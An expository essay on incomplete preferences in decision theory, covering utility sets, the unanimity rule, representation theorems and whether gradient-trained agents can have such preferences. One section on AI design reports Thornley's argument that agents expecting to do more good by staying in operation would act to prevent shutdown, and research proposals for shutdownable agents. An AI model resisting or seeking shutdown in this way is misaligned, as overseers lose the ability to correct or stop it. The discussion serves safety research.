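# Incomplete preferences as sets of utility functions, and whether trained agents can have them

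## What incomplete preferences are and what training an agent involves

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, rules out such preferences because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, thought the assumption that preferences are complete was dubious. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called it the one axiom that is hard to accept even as a standard for ideally rational agents. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, cite both remarks and regard the case for allowing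 incomplete preferences as settled.

More recently the idea has spread from economics and philosophy to AI design, where some researchers want to build agents with incomplete preferences. AI agents are usually built by training a neural network through many small, approximate corrections. It is an open question whether this process can produce an agent whose preferences have the structure that decision theorists describe.

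### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

A preference relation records, for each pair of options X and Y, whether an agent holds X to be at least as good as Y. The agent prefers X to Y if it holds X to be at least as good as Y but does not hold Y to be at least as good as X. It is indifferent if it holds each to be at least as good as the other. If it holds neither to be at least as good as the other, X and Y are incomparable for that agent, which *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) calls a preferential gap. A relation is complete if no pair is incomparable. It is transitive if an agent that holds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, always holds X at least as good as Z.

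According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but does not require it to make one about every pair of options. Instead of completeness, most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the missing rankings can be filled in without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

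Options usually have uncertain results, so we can treat each one as a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of a lottery as the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. For a lottery p, this is U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x), summed over all outcomes x.

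The central axiom of the theory is independence. Suppose an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q. One gamble yields p with some probability and a third lottery r otherwise, and a second gamble is the same but with q in place of p. Independence requires the agent to prefer the first gamble, because r is common to both and should make no difference. Conversely, an agent that prefers the first gamble must prefer p to q. McCarthy and colleagues add that independence is plausible for gambles but not for every kind of mixture. For example, few people's preferences among blends of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it.

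Incomplete preferences can satisfy both transitivity and independence. Decision theorists represent them with a set of utility functions, called the utility set, instead of a single function. Under the unanimity rule, the agent prefers p to q exactly when every function in the set gives p the higher expected utility. If some functions favour p and others favour q, the two are incomparable. McCarthy and colleagues state the rule for "at least as good as" instead, and the two versions can differ only when some function gives p and q equal expected utility. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that, for a suitably well-behaved space of outcomes, any relation that satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness can be represented in this way.

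### The small-improvement test

A patient is losing both her sight and her hearing, and she can choose among four treatments, each of which restores at most one of them. Treatment A restores sight with probability 0.60 and hearing with probability 0.30, and fails with probability 0.10. For simplicity, her first utility function assigns 1 to restored sight and 0 to everything else, and her second assigns 1 to restored hearing and 0 to everything else. The expected utility of A is then 0.60 under the first function and 0.30 under the second.

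| Option | First utility | Second utility | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A+ | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

These four options form six pairs, and the unanimity rule ranks only one of them, placing A+ above A because both functions do. The functions disagree about the other five pairs. Even C, which looks mediocre, is better than A+ by 0.05 under the second function. The first function orders the treatments A+, A, C, B, and the second orders them B, C, A+, A. Each order is one way to complete the patient's preferences in Jeffrey's sense.

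Suppose an observer doesn't know the utilities and sees only that the patient sometimes picks A and sometimes picks B. Indifference would explain this just as well. A patient who cared only about the average of the two utilities would value A and B at 0.45 each and might toss a coin. The observer can tell the two patients apart by improving A slightly to A+. The averaging patient values A+ at 0.50, so she now takes it over B every time. The patient with two utilities prefers A+ to A but still does not rank A+ against B. She was therefore not indifferent between A and B, because if she had been, she would also prefer A+ to B.

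No single utility function can reproduce this pattern. It would have to give A and B the same value, and A+ and B the same value, but give A+ a higher value than A. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives an ice cream example in which someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. The argument is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces a hint of it to Leonard Savage in 1954 and a fuller version to Duncan Luce in 1958, who credited Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to careers. In his example, neither a legal nor a musical career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.

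The test rules out indifference, but it does not by itself establish incomparability. Some philosophers reply that in cases like Raz's it is merely vague which career is better. Ruth Chang argues that the careers are comparable by a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". The vagueness reply makes little difference to someone designing an agent, because one can again model a vague ranking as a utility set with a unanimity rule. Each utility function in the set gives a precise ranking, and one option counts as better than another only if all the rankings agree that it is.

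Poor discrimination is a more troublesome explanation. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a decision-maker with a single utility function who declines to choose whenever two options differ in utility by no more than some threshold. If the threshold is 0.04 and the utilities of A, B and A+ are 0.45, 0.47 and 0.50, this decision-maker prefers A+ to A but ranks neither against B, and so passes the small-improvement test with only one utility function. A longer chain of options distinguishes this decision-maker from the patient, who has two utility functions. If we add a treatment slightly worse than A, with values 0.55 and 0.25 under her two functions, she prefers A+ to A and A to the new treatment, but still ranks none of the three against B. A single utility function with a fixed threshold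 can't produce these preferences, because A+ and the new treatment would differ by more than twice the threshold, and B could not be within the threshold of both.

### Why anyone would want such an agent

One reason to allow for incomplete preferences is to represent people as they are. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) describes a choice between a treatment that offers 20 more years of life at 70 percent quality and one that offers 15 years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, so a system built on that formula would recommend the first. But a patient may reject the formula without having another to replace it.

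Benavoli and colleagues see the same difficulty in adapting large language models to human preferences. Developers usually ask people to pick the better of two answers, then train the model on their picks. Someone who finds the two answers incomparable cannot say so. She has to pick one and may pick the other next time, so she appears to have a complete ranking and to make mistakes in reporting it. An assistant that can represent an unresolved trade-off can at least leave the decision to her.

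The other reason concerns shutdown. An agent with complete preferences could be indifferent between being shut down now and later, but Thornley describes this as a knife edge, because any improvement to the later option gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown and any improvement to the earlier one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that, under his assumptions, agents that expect to do more good by staying in operation will act to prevent shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between possible "lives" of the same length but not between lives of different lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies his training method to language models.

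The incompleteness he has in mind is more extreme than the ice-cream eater's. Enough raisins in the mint would make her choose pistachio, whereas no improvement, however large, should lead the agent to prefer one length of life to another. Benavoli and colleagues favour incompleteness for assistants, but they handle shutdown differently, by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks.

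### How gradient-based training works

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given an input, such as a description of a lottery, it returns an output, such as a utility. Training is the search for good values of the parameters. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a collection of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

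new parameter = old parameter − step size × gradient

For example, suppose the only parameter is an estimate of A+'s second utility, whose true value is 0.35, and every other value in the table is correct. The estimate starts at 0.50, the loss is the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient is then twice the error, so each step removes a fifth of the remaining error. After four steps, the estimate is about 0.411 and the loss has fallen from 0.0225 to below 0.004. But 0.411 is still above C's 0.40, so an agent using this estimate would prefer A+ to C, even though the two are incomparable under the true values. A fifth step lowers the estimate to about 0.399, which makes the two incomparable again. Further steps bring the estimate closer to 0.35 but never exactly to it.

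In real training, developers rarely know the true utilities and have to work from a person's choices or from a reward. They also compute each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so individual steps vary around the direction that the full data would give. The loss of a large network has no simple bowl shape, and developers stop when the budget runs out or progress slows, so they may not have found the lowest point.

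A low loss on the training examples also does not determine how the network will rank pairs of lotteries outside those examples. There are infinitely many possible lotteries but only finitely many examples, and many parameter settings fit the same examples while ranking other pairs differently.

In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the agent for what it does rather than giving it a correct answer to match. Thornley and colleagues train simple agents to move through small grids with REINFORCE, a gradient method from 1992. The agent acts partly at random, and each update makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The updates are noisy because they depend on which actions the agent happened to try.

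### Computing utilities or behaving as if one had them

A designer can use this machinery to train two different things. One is a network that takes an option and returns several utilities, one for each function in the utility set. A separate hand-written step then applies the unanimity rule. Benavoli and colleagues do something close to this, although instead of a neural network they use Gaussian processes, a statistical method that yields a probability distribution over functions. In one of their simulations, a person has two hidden utilities for options that lie along a line. The option at 6.8 has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, so it beats the option at 2.8, which has 7.25 and 1.79. The option at 5.2 has 9.1 and 8.88. Neither it nor the option at 6.8 is better on both utilities, so the person keeps both options. From 100 choices of this kind, the method recovers two functions that lead to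 the same choices. Incomparability is explicit in such a design, and anyone can inspect the numbers behind it. The risk is that the numbers are wrong, as with A+ and C after four steps.

The other target is a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, possibly at random. A policy network returns probabilities of actions and may contain nothing that corresponds to a set of utility functions. It has incomplete preferences only in the sense that it chooses as an agent with such a set might choose. Decision theorists are used to speaking this way. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that an agent whose choices satisfy certain constraints can be represented as having numerical beliefs and desires, and that the theory does not presuppose that the agent has precise numbers of either kind. Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. On their definition, an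 agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X deterministically, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them stochastically, even if it picks X 60 percent of the time.

This definition makes preferences measurable, but applying it to a trained policy takes care. An agent that is indifferent between two options may choose randomly between them, so an experimenter still has to offer improved versions of each. Neural policies also commonly convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly 0 or 1. Under a literal reading of the definition, such an agent would have no preferences at all, even between A+ and A. The experimenter therefore has to count a choice as deterministic when its probability is above some cut-off, and has to decide where that cut-off lies.

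## What the theorems of Aumann, Bewley and their successors guarantee

The patient's example derived her preferences from two utility functions. Representation theorems start instead from a preference relation and show that, if it satisfies certain axioms, there are utilities that reproduce it. Economists have proved several such theorems for incomplete preferences since 1962. In some, the utilities recover only what the agent prefers, while in others they also recover which pairs are incomparable.

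In the examples below, the patient's first function is her sight utility and her second is her hearing utility.

### Aumann's single utility

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but does not assume that any two options are comparable. He looked for a single utility function u whose expected value U respects the agent's preferences in the following sense:

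- if the agent prefers p to q, then U(p) > U(q);
- if the agent is indifferent between p and q, then U(p) = U(q).

Both conditions hold in one direction only. If p and q are incomparable, U may rank either one higher or tie them. The average of the patient's two utilities is a function of this kind. It rises whenever both utilities rise, so it places A+ above A, as she does. But it also places A+ above B and A above C, although she ranks neither pair, and it ties A with B. Someone who knew only the average could not tell which of these rankings were hers. Andrikopoulos (2020), in *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations*, makes the general point that if U(p) is at least U(q), it follows only that the agent does not prefer q to p.

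Such a function is still useful for choosing. If p has the highest U in a menu, the agent prefers no other option in the menu to p, because any option it preferred would have a higher U. So p is maximal. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, notes that Aumann saw this as the main merit of his approach. A machine that maximised the average on the patient's behalf would never pick a treatment when she preferred another one on the menu, but its own preferences would be complete, like those of the averaging patient in the small-improvement test.

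Two years later, in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that the paper's Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference relation, or under a stronger continuity assumption. Evren cites both the paper and its correction for a partial converse to the point about menus. If a menu is a polyhedron, with flat sides and finitely many corners, then every maximal lottery in it maximises some utility that respects all the agent's strict preferences.

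### Bewley's set of probabilities

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, dropped completeness for a different reason. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Bewley wanted a rigorous version of this distinction. In his model there are finitely many states of the world, and an option f specifies a lottery f(s) for each state s. The agent knows the probabilities within each lottery but generally not the probabilities of the states. Given his axioms, there is one utility function and a closed, convex set Π of probability distributions over states such that the agent prefers f to g exactly when

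Σ π(s)U(f(s)) > Σ π(s)U(g(s)) for every π in Π,

where each sum runs over all the states. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.

For example, suppose a second patient has an infection that may be bacterial or viral, and the evidence puts the probability that it is bacterial somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. An antibiotic cures every bacterial case and no viral ones. Another drug cures half the cases of either kind. If a cure has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, the antibiotic's expected utility lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and the other drug's is 0.5, so the two are incomparable. If a laboratory test narrows the range to between 0.55 and 0.6, the patient prefers the antibiotic. No laboratory test would help the patient who has to weigh her sight against her hearing, because she lacks a rate of exchange between them.

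Bewley gets a single utility function because he assumes that an agent that knows the state can compare any two lotteries, and that it ranks them the same way in every state. He does not assume completeness elsewhere. His other main assumptions are that preferences satisfy independence, that strict preference is transitive, that an option that is better in every state is better overall, and that sufficiently small changes to the options do not overturn a strict preference. Preferences are complete exactly when Π contains only one distribution.

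Bewley's theorem therefore does not cover treatments A, B and C, whose probabilities are all known. He says that incompleteness in his theory applies only to gambles on events of unknown probability, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is otherwise unchanged. He also says that the theorem is not original and that work by Aumann, Smith and Walley essentially contains the proofs. The new part, he claimed, was his emphasis on inertia, the assumption that an agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers.

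### The exact representation by a set of utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already suggested representing incomplete preferences by several utilities, but did not develop the idea. According to McCarthy and colleagues, Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells proved a theorem in 1998 for any finite set of outcomes. Dubra and colleagues then proved it for any compact metric space of outcomes, such as all survival times from 0 to 100 years.

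The finite version needs three axioms. Write p ≿ q for "the agent holds p to be at least as good as q".

- The relation ≿ is a preorder, meaning that it is transitive and that every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- It satisfies independence: p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- It is continuous: for any lotteries p, q, r and s, the set of weights α for which αp + (1 − α)q ≿ αr + (1 − α)s is closed. If the comparison holds for α = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, it must also hold for α = 0.

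Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, restates the result in this form. A relation satisfies the three axioms if and only if there is a set of utility functions such that

p ≿ q exactly when U(p) ≥ U(q) for every u in the set.

Unlike Aumann's conditions, this one runs in both directions, so the set also determines which pairs are incomparable.

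Independence also distinguishes such an agent from the decision-maker with poor discrimination, who has a single utility function and a threshold of 0.04. This decision-maker prefers A+ to A because their utilities differ by 0.05. If each is mixed half and half with the same third lottery, the difference shrinks to 0.025, which is below the threshold, and the preference disappears. Evren finds the same failure in a theory by Manzini and Mariotti that represents options by intervals of utility. In that theory, a preference between p and q typically disappears when both are mixed with a large enough share of r. An experimenter can therefore tell the two kinds of agent apart by mixing options with a third lottery, as well as by lengthening the chain of improvements.

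### The proof for finitely many outcomes

If there are n outcomes, a lottery is a list of n probabilities, and the difference p − q between two lotteries p and q is a list of n numbers that add up to zero. The proof turns a question about pairs of lotteries into one about the geometry of these differences.

**Whether p ≿ q depends only on the direction of p − q.** Suppose r ≿ s and p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive number λ. Let α = 1/(1 + λ). Then αp + (1 − α)s and αq + (1 − α)r are the same lottery. Because r ≿ s, independence gives αq + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)s. Replacing the left-hand side with the equal lottery gives αp + (1 − α)s ≿ αq + (1 − α)s. Both sides contain the same share of s, so by independence we can remove it, leaving p ≿ q.

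One preference therefore commits an agent to infinitely many others. The patient prefers A+ to A, and A+ raises the chances of restoring sight and hearing by 0.05 each. She must then also prefer a treatment with chances of 0.30 and 0.50 to one with chances of 0.20 and 0.40, because it raises each chance by 0.10, twice as much.

**The favourable differences form a convex cone.** Let K be the set of all differences λ(p − q) for which λ is positive and p ≿ q. This is the dominance cone, and by the previous step p ≿ q exactly when p − q belongs to K. By construction, one can multiply any member of K by a positive number without leaving K. One can also add two members. If p ≿ q and r ≿ s, then independence gives

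½p + ½r ≿ ½q + ½r ≿ ½q + ½s,

and transitivity connects the two ends. The difference between the ends is half the sum of p − q and r − s, so the sum is in K as well. A set with these two properties is a convex cone. We can draw the patient's on a sheet of paper, with the change in the chance of restoring sight along one axis and the change in the chance of restoring hearing along the other. Her dominance cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither chance falls.

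McCarthy and colleagues show that the continuity axiom holds exactly when the cone K contains the endpoint of every line segment whose other points all lie in K. With finitely many outcomes, this means K includes its whole boundary.

If a difference v lies outside K, then a hyperplane (a flat surface) separates v from K, because K is closed and convex. This means there are numbers u(1), …, u(n) such that the weighted sum Σ u(x)c(x) is at least 0 for every c in K, while Σ u(x)v(x) is below 0. The dividing value can be 0 because K is a cone. If some c in K had a negative sum, then multiplying c by a large enough number would produce a member of K whose sum was below any given dividing value. The numbers u(1), …, u(n) are a utility function, and its weighted sum for p − q is U(p) − U(q).

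The last step of the proof is to collect every utility function that gives each member of K a sum of at least 0. Together, these functions reproduce the preferences. If p ≿ q, then p − q is in K, so every function in the collection gives p at least as much expected utility as q. If p is not at least as good as q, then p − q lies outside K, and the function that separates it from K gives p less expected utility than q.

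The picture also shows how incomparability differs from indifference. Two lotteries p and q are incomparable when both p − q and q − p lie outside K, and the agent is indifferent between them when both lie inside. Changing from B to A+ raises the patient's chance of regaining her sight by 0.35 and lowers her chance of regaining her hearing by 0.25. The hearing utility separates this change from the quarter-plane, and the sight utility separates the reverse change from it. Both changes therefore lie outside, so A+ and B are incomparable.

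Proving the converse of the theorem requires no geometry. If we take any set of utility functions, compute expected utilities, and apply the unanimity rule, the resulting relation satisfies all three axioms. A designer can therefore train a network to return utilities for outcomes and write the averaging and the unanimity rule by hand. Training errors may give that agent the wrong preferences, but they cannot make the preferences intransitive or violate independence. This guarantee no longer holds if the network instead takes a whole lottery as its input and returns a value that is not an average over outcomes.

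For a trained policy, the designer needs the harder direction of the theorem, from the agent's preferences to the utilities. This direction requires the axioms to hold exactly for every pair of lotteries. Approximate training is likely to produce preferences that violate independence on a few pairs or by a small amount, and the theorem does not cover such preferences.

### In what sense the utility set is unique

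Ordinary expected utility theory determines a utility function up to its zero and its unit, as with scales of temperature. A utility set has more freedom. Given a set 𝒰, form every function of the type

λ₁u₁ + … + λₖuₖ + θ,

where the u's come from 𝒰, the λ's are zero or positive, and θ is any constant. Then add the limits of all sequences of such functions. Two sets represent the same preferences, on the version of the rule with "at least as good as", if and only if this procedure turns them into the same larger set. Dubra and colleagues proved uniqueness in this sense, and McCarthy and colleagues extended it to a more abstract setting.

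So adding any weighted average of the sight and hearing utilities to the patient's set leaves her preferences unchanged. Rescaling either utility separately also leaves them unchanged. If the hearing utility assigned 2 to restored hearing instead of 1, every comparison between treatments would be the same, but the average of the two utilities would be 0.60 for A and 0.75 for B instead of 0.45 for both. Her preferences don't determine the relative scale of her two utilities, so they don't determine which average is right. An agent that uses an average when its utilities disagree is using a trade-off set by its designer or by accidents of training.

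Evren removes part of this freedom by choosing two lotteries, one of which the agent prefers to the other, and rescaling every utility so that the better lottery has value 1 and the worse has value 0. The set is then unique up to taking weighted averages and limits, and it has a largest and a smallest version. The smallest consists of the functions that are not averages of others, together with their limits. The choice of lotteries is arbitrary, however, and it affects the values. Suppose the worse lottery is certain failure. If the better one restores either sight or hearing, with a chance of 0.5 each, then restored sight and restored hearing both get the value 2 in their respective utilities. If the chances are 0.25 for sight and 0.75 for hearing, the values are 4 and 4/3.

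Two sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences even if they have no function in common, so anyone comparing a learned set with a true one should compare their dominance cones.

### When beliefs and tastes both vary

Bewley's agent is unsure of the probabilities, while Dubra and colleagues' agent has not settled how to value the outcomes. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012), by Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, calls these indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. A patient can have both at once if she doesn't know which disease she has and can't weigh sight against hearing.

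To represent her preferences, we can use a set Φ of pairs, each of which combines a probability distribution π over states with a utility function u. She prefers f to g exactly when

Σ π(s)U(f(s)) > Σ π(s)U(g(s)) for every pair (π, u) in Φ.

This reduces to Bewley's representation if every pair contains the same utility function, and only tastes are incomplete if every pair contains the same probabilities. McCarthy and colleagues list Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) and Nau (2006) among the theories in which both beliefs and tastes can be incomplete, and Leonetti credits Galaabaatar and Karni with representations that combine several probability distributions with several utilities. Pairs can also tie particular beliefs to particular tastes. For example, a person may take seriously one expert who thinks a disease likely and cares most about sight, and another who thinks it unlikely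 and cares most about hearing, without taking seriously the first expert's beliefs combined with the second's values.

When pairs differ in both beliefs and tastes, rather than in only one of them, averaging their evaluations can produce one that no single pair could. Suppose one pair gives disease 1 a probability of 0.8 and values only sight, while the other gives it a probability of 0.2 and values only hearing. The agent follows the unanimity rule, so it also respects the average of the two evaluations. That average gives sight a weight of 0.4 and hearing a weight of 0.1 if she has disease 1, and the reverse if she has disease 2. No single probability distribution and utility function can produce these weights, because sight is worth four times as much as hearing in one state and a quarter as much in the other. An observer who sees only the agent's preferences cannot tell whether this hybrid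 evaluation belongs to the set. A theory that wants utilities to be the same in every state therefore needs an extra axiom to ensure this, or must at least treat the hybrids as by-products.

A designer who gives an agent a set of beliefs should expect evidence to shrink the set, and with it the number of incomparable pairs. Incompleteness in tastes persists however much the agent learns about the world, so an agent meant to permanently leave certain trade-offs to its user needs this kind of incompleteness.

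### Why comparisons cannot be both closed and open

The theorem of Dubra and colleagues uses "at least as good as", whereas Bewley's uses strict preference. The resulting weak and strict unanimity rules can differ when a utility scores two options equally. Let A′ be a treatment that restores sight with probability 0.60, as A does, and hearing with probability 0.35, where A has 0.30. The weak rule ranks A′ above A, because no utility scores A higher and one scores A′ higher. The strict rule requires every utility to score A′ higher, and the sight utility scores them equally, so A′ and A are incomparable. Such ties occur whenever two options differ only in something that one of the utilities ignores.

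Both rules have a flaw in this case. Under the weak rule, lowering A′'s chance of restoring sight even slightly, from 0.60 to 0.5999, removes the preference for it over A. Under the strict rule, treatments with the same 0.35 chance of restoring hearing as A′, and chances of restoring sight of 0.61, 0.601, 0.6001 and so on, are all better than A, but their limit, A′, is not even at least as good as A.

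David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that no rule can give an agent an incomplete preorder over lotteries that is both closed and open, unless the agent has no strict preferences at all. A preorder is closed if "at least as good as" always still holds in the limit, and open if sufficiently small changes to the lotteries never undo a strict preference. The theorem holds on any connected set, and the set of lotteries is connected because one can get from any lottery to any other by gradually changing the mixture.

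Suppose the agent prefers x to y, and consider the set of all lotteries that are better than y or worse than x. This set is open, because a small enough change to a lottery preserves a strict preference. It is also closed, because it equals the set of lotteries that are at least as good as y or at most as good as x, which is closed. The two sets are equal because a lottery exactly as good as y is worse than x, and one exactly as good as x is better than y. In a connected space, the only non-empty set that is both open and closed is the whole space, so every lottery is better than y or worse than x.

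Now suppose v and w are incomparable, and v is better than y. Repeating the argument with v in place of x shows that w is either better than y or worse than v. It can't be worse than v, so it is better than y. The set of lotteries worse than both v and w therefore contains y, and it is open. It is also closed, because a lottery that is at most as good as both cannot be exactly as good as either one, or v and w would be comparable. So this set too is the whole space, which is a contradiction because v would then be worse than itself. If v is worse than x instead, the same argument with the order reversed also gives a contradiction.

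The theorem limits how robust an agent's incomplete preferences can be to small changes in the options. Every incomparability survives such changes if the preorder is closed, and every strict preference does if it is open. An agent with incomplete preferences can't have both properties, so whichever rule the designer picks, some comparisons will have a margin of zero, where the margin is the smallest difference in utility on which a comparison depends. Under the weak rule, these include some of the agent's preferences, such as the one for A′ over A, and under the strict rule, they include some pairs that the agent doesn't rank.

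Evren studies strict preferences that are open, meaning that they survive small changes to the lotteries. If such a preference is also transitive, satisfies independence, is not empty, and never ranks a lottery above itself, then there is a compact set of continuous utility functions such that the agent prefers p to q exactly when every function in the set gives p a higher expected utility. For finitely many outcomes, "compact" means closed and bounded. Compactness guarantees that some function in the set gives p the smallest advantage over q, so every preference has a positive margin. Without compactness, the advantages could get arbitrarily close to zero. Two further axioms add indifference, which holds exactly when every function gives p and q the same expected utility.

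Evren wanted to make choices easier to compute. Each function in his set respects every strict preference, as Aumann's does, so maximising any one of them yields a maximal option. The weak rule does not ensure this. For example, maximising the patient's sight utility alone could select A even when A′ is available, although the weak rule ranks A′ higher. Choosing better functions does not solve the problem. If a compact set represents an agent's preferences under the weak rule, and every function in it respects all strict preferences, then the preferences are complete or the agent has no strict preferences.

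Under the strict rule, the agent can pass up an improvement that has no downside. It does not prefer A′ to A, although A′ is better for her hearing and no worse for her sight. Evren concedes that this is a normative disadvantage but considers it reasonable if one treats the representation as a tool for analysis. Galaabaatar and Karni try to keep both kinds of continuity. They start from an open strict preference and define a separate, closed relation of weak preference, so one option can be weakly preferred to another, without the reverse holding, and still not be strictly preferred to it. Evren replies that one must then decide which relation guides the agent's choices, which again means choosing between the rules.

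For an agent with learned utilities, the strict rule seems the better default, because it gives the agent exactly those preferences that a small enough error in the utilities cannot erase. The weak rule is preferable where it would be a serious drawback to pass up improvements in one utility that lower no other. But the designer must then ensure that exact ties stay exact, for instance by hand-coding the sight utility so that it does not depend on hearing, instead of leaving the network to learn this.

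### What fails without continuity

A third patient gives sight absolute priority. She compares treatments by their chance of restoring sight, and looks at hearing only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but no set of real-valued utilities represents them. Any utility that gave hearing positive weight would allow a large gain in hearing to outweigh a small enough loss of sight, a trade she never accepts. If no utility gives hearing any weight, A and A′ are tied under all of them, but she prefers A′.

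Her dominance cone lacks part of its boundary. It contains a large loss of hearing combined with any gain in sight, however tiny, but not the loss of hearing alone. The step of the proof that separates a difference from the cone then fails, because no hyperplane has the loss of hearing strictly on one side and the whole cone on the other. Preferences of this type are called lexicographic. Benavoli and colleagues want an assistant to give a shutdown instruction this kind of absolute priority, which ordinary utility sets cannot express.

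Some structure remains even without continuity. McCarthy and colleagues point out that a preorder on lotteries satisfies independence if and only if one can represent it by expected values that are vectors instead of single numbers. The third patient's vectors list the chance of restoring sight and then the chance of restoring hearing, and she compares the chances in that order.

When there are infinitely many outcomes, a weak form of continuity may also not be enough to guarantee a utility set. The proof for finitely many outcomes requires K to contain the end points of line segments. In spaces with uncountably many dimensions, a convex cone can meet this condition and still have points outside it that no hyperplane separates from it. McCarthy and colleagues construct such a cone from an example by Victor Klee, and show that preferences without a utility set exist in every space of this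 size. Shapley and Baucells had avoided the problem by requiring the cone to have an interior, but Dubra and colleagues objected that it was hard to see what this meant for preferences. McCarthy and colleagues interpret it as requiring one comparison whose gap in value is so large that every other gap is at most a finite multiple of it. They also prove that a countable list of comparisons is enough if every gap is at most a finite multiple of one on the list.

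Leonetti finds the same boundary for lotteries that each involve finitely many outcomes. If the set of possible outcomes is finite or countable, independence and a continuity axiom for sequences of lotteries guarantee a utility set. If it is uncountable, there are always preferences that satisfy both axioms but have no utility set. This does not contradict the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which assumes a stronger continuity axiom. For them, surviving ten years and one second for certain is close to surviving ten years for certain, because every continuous utility function gives the two nearly the same value. For Leonetti, lotteries converge only if their expected values converge under every utility function, including functions that jump at exactly ten years. Fewer sequences converge in this sense, so his axiom rules out fewer preferences. The stronger axiom gives Dubra and colleagues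 a set of continuous utility functions, and standard neural networks also compute continuous functions.

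## How many utility functions are needed

A neural network has a fixed number of outputs, so a designer who trains one to return utilities must choose how many in advance. The representation theorems, however, allow the utility set to be infinite. Whether a finite number is enough depends on the shape of the dominance cone.

### When a finite set is exact

Each utility function splits the possible differences between lotteries into two halves, those that lower expected utility and those that raise it or leave it unchanged. The dominance cone contains the differences that don't lower expected utility under any of the functions. If there are finitely many functions, the cone has finitely many flat faces. Conversely, if a cone has finitely many flat faces, one function per face represents the preferences exactly. If the cone also has an interior, no smaller set of functions can represent them.

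An infinite utility set can still have a cone of this kind. Suppose an agent ranks n outcomes from best to worst, and prefers one lottery to another only if the first is better under every utility function consistent with that ranking. There are infinitely many such functions. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) shows that it is enough to compare, for each k, the lotteries' probabilities of giving one of the k best outcomes. Each comparison uses a function that assigns 1 to the k best outcomes and 0 to the rest. The comparison for k = n is trivial, so n − 1 functions give the same preferences as the infinite set.

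A finite set is also enough when all of an agent's preferences follow, by the axioms, from a finite list of comparisons. Similarly, *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) notes that with finitely many alternatives, finitely many linear inequalities define the utilities compatible with a preference. But the number of functions needed can far exceed the number of comparisons. Twenty comparisons can require up to 20 functions with four outcomes, 36 with five and 170 with six.

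With three outcomes, such as restored sight, restored hearing and failure, the differences between lotteries lie in a plane. A closed convex cone with an interior is a wedge with two edges, a half-plane with one, or the whole plane, so two utility functions are enough. A cone without an interior can need three. For example, an agent that ranks no two different lotteries needs three functions, each of which assigns 1 to a different outcome and 0 to the other two. No probability can rise without another falling, so no lottery scores at least as high as a different one on all three functions.

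### What a finite subset gets wrong

Suppose a designer keeps only some of the functions in a utility set. If every function in the full set favours p over q, then every function in the subset does too, so no true preference becomes incomparability. (Under the weak rule, a preference can become indifference if the designer drops every function that separated the two options.) But the agent will now rank any pair that was incomparable only because of the dropped functions. A finite subset can therefore produce false dominance but never false incomparability, provided that the values of the remaining functions are correct. In the extreme case, an agent that kept only the first patient's sight utility would rank all six pairs of her treatments, although she ranks only one. False dominance is the more worrying error in an assistant that is supposed to leave unresolved trade-offs to its user.

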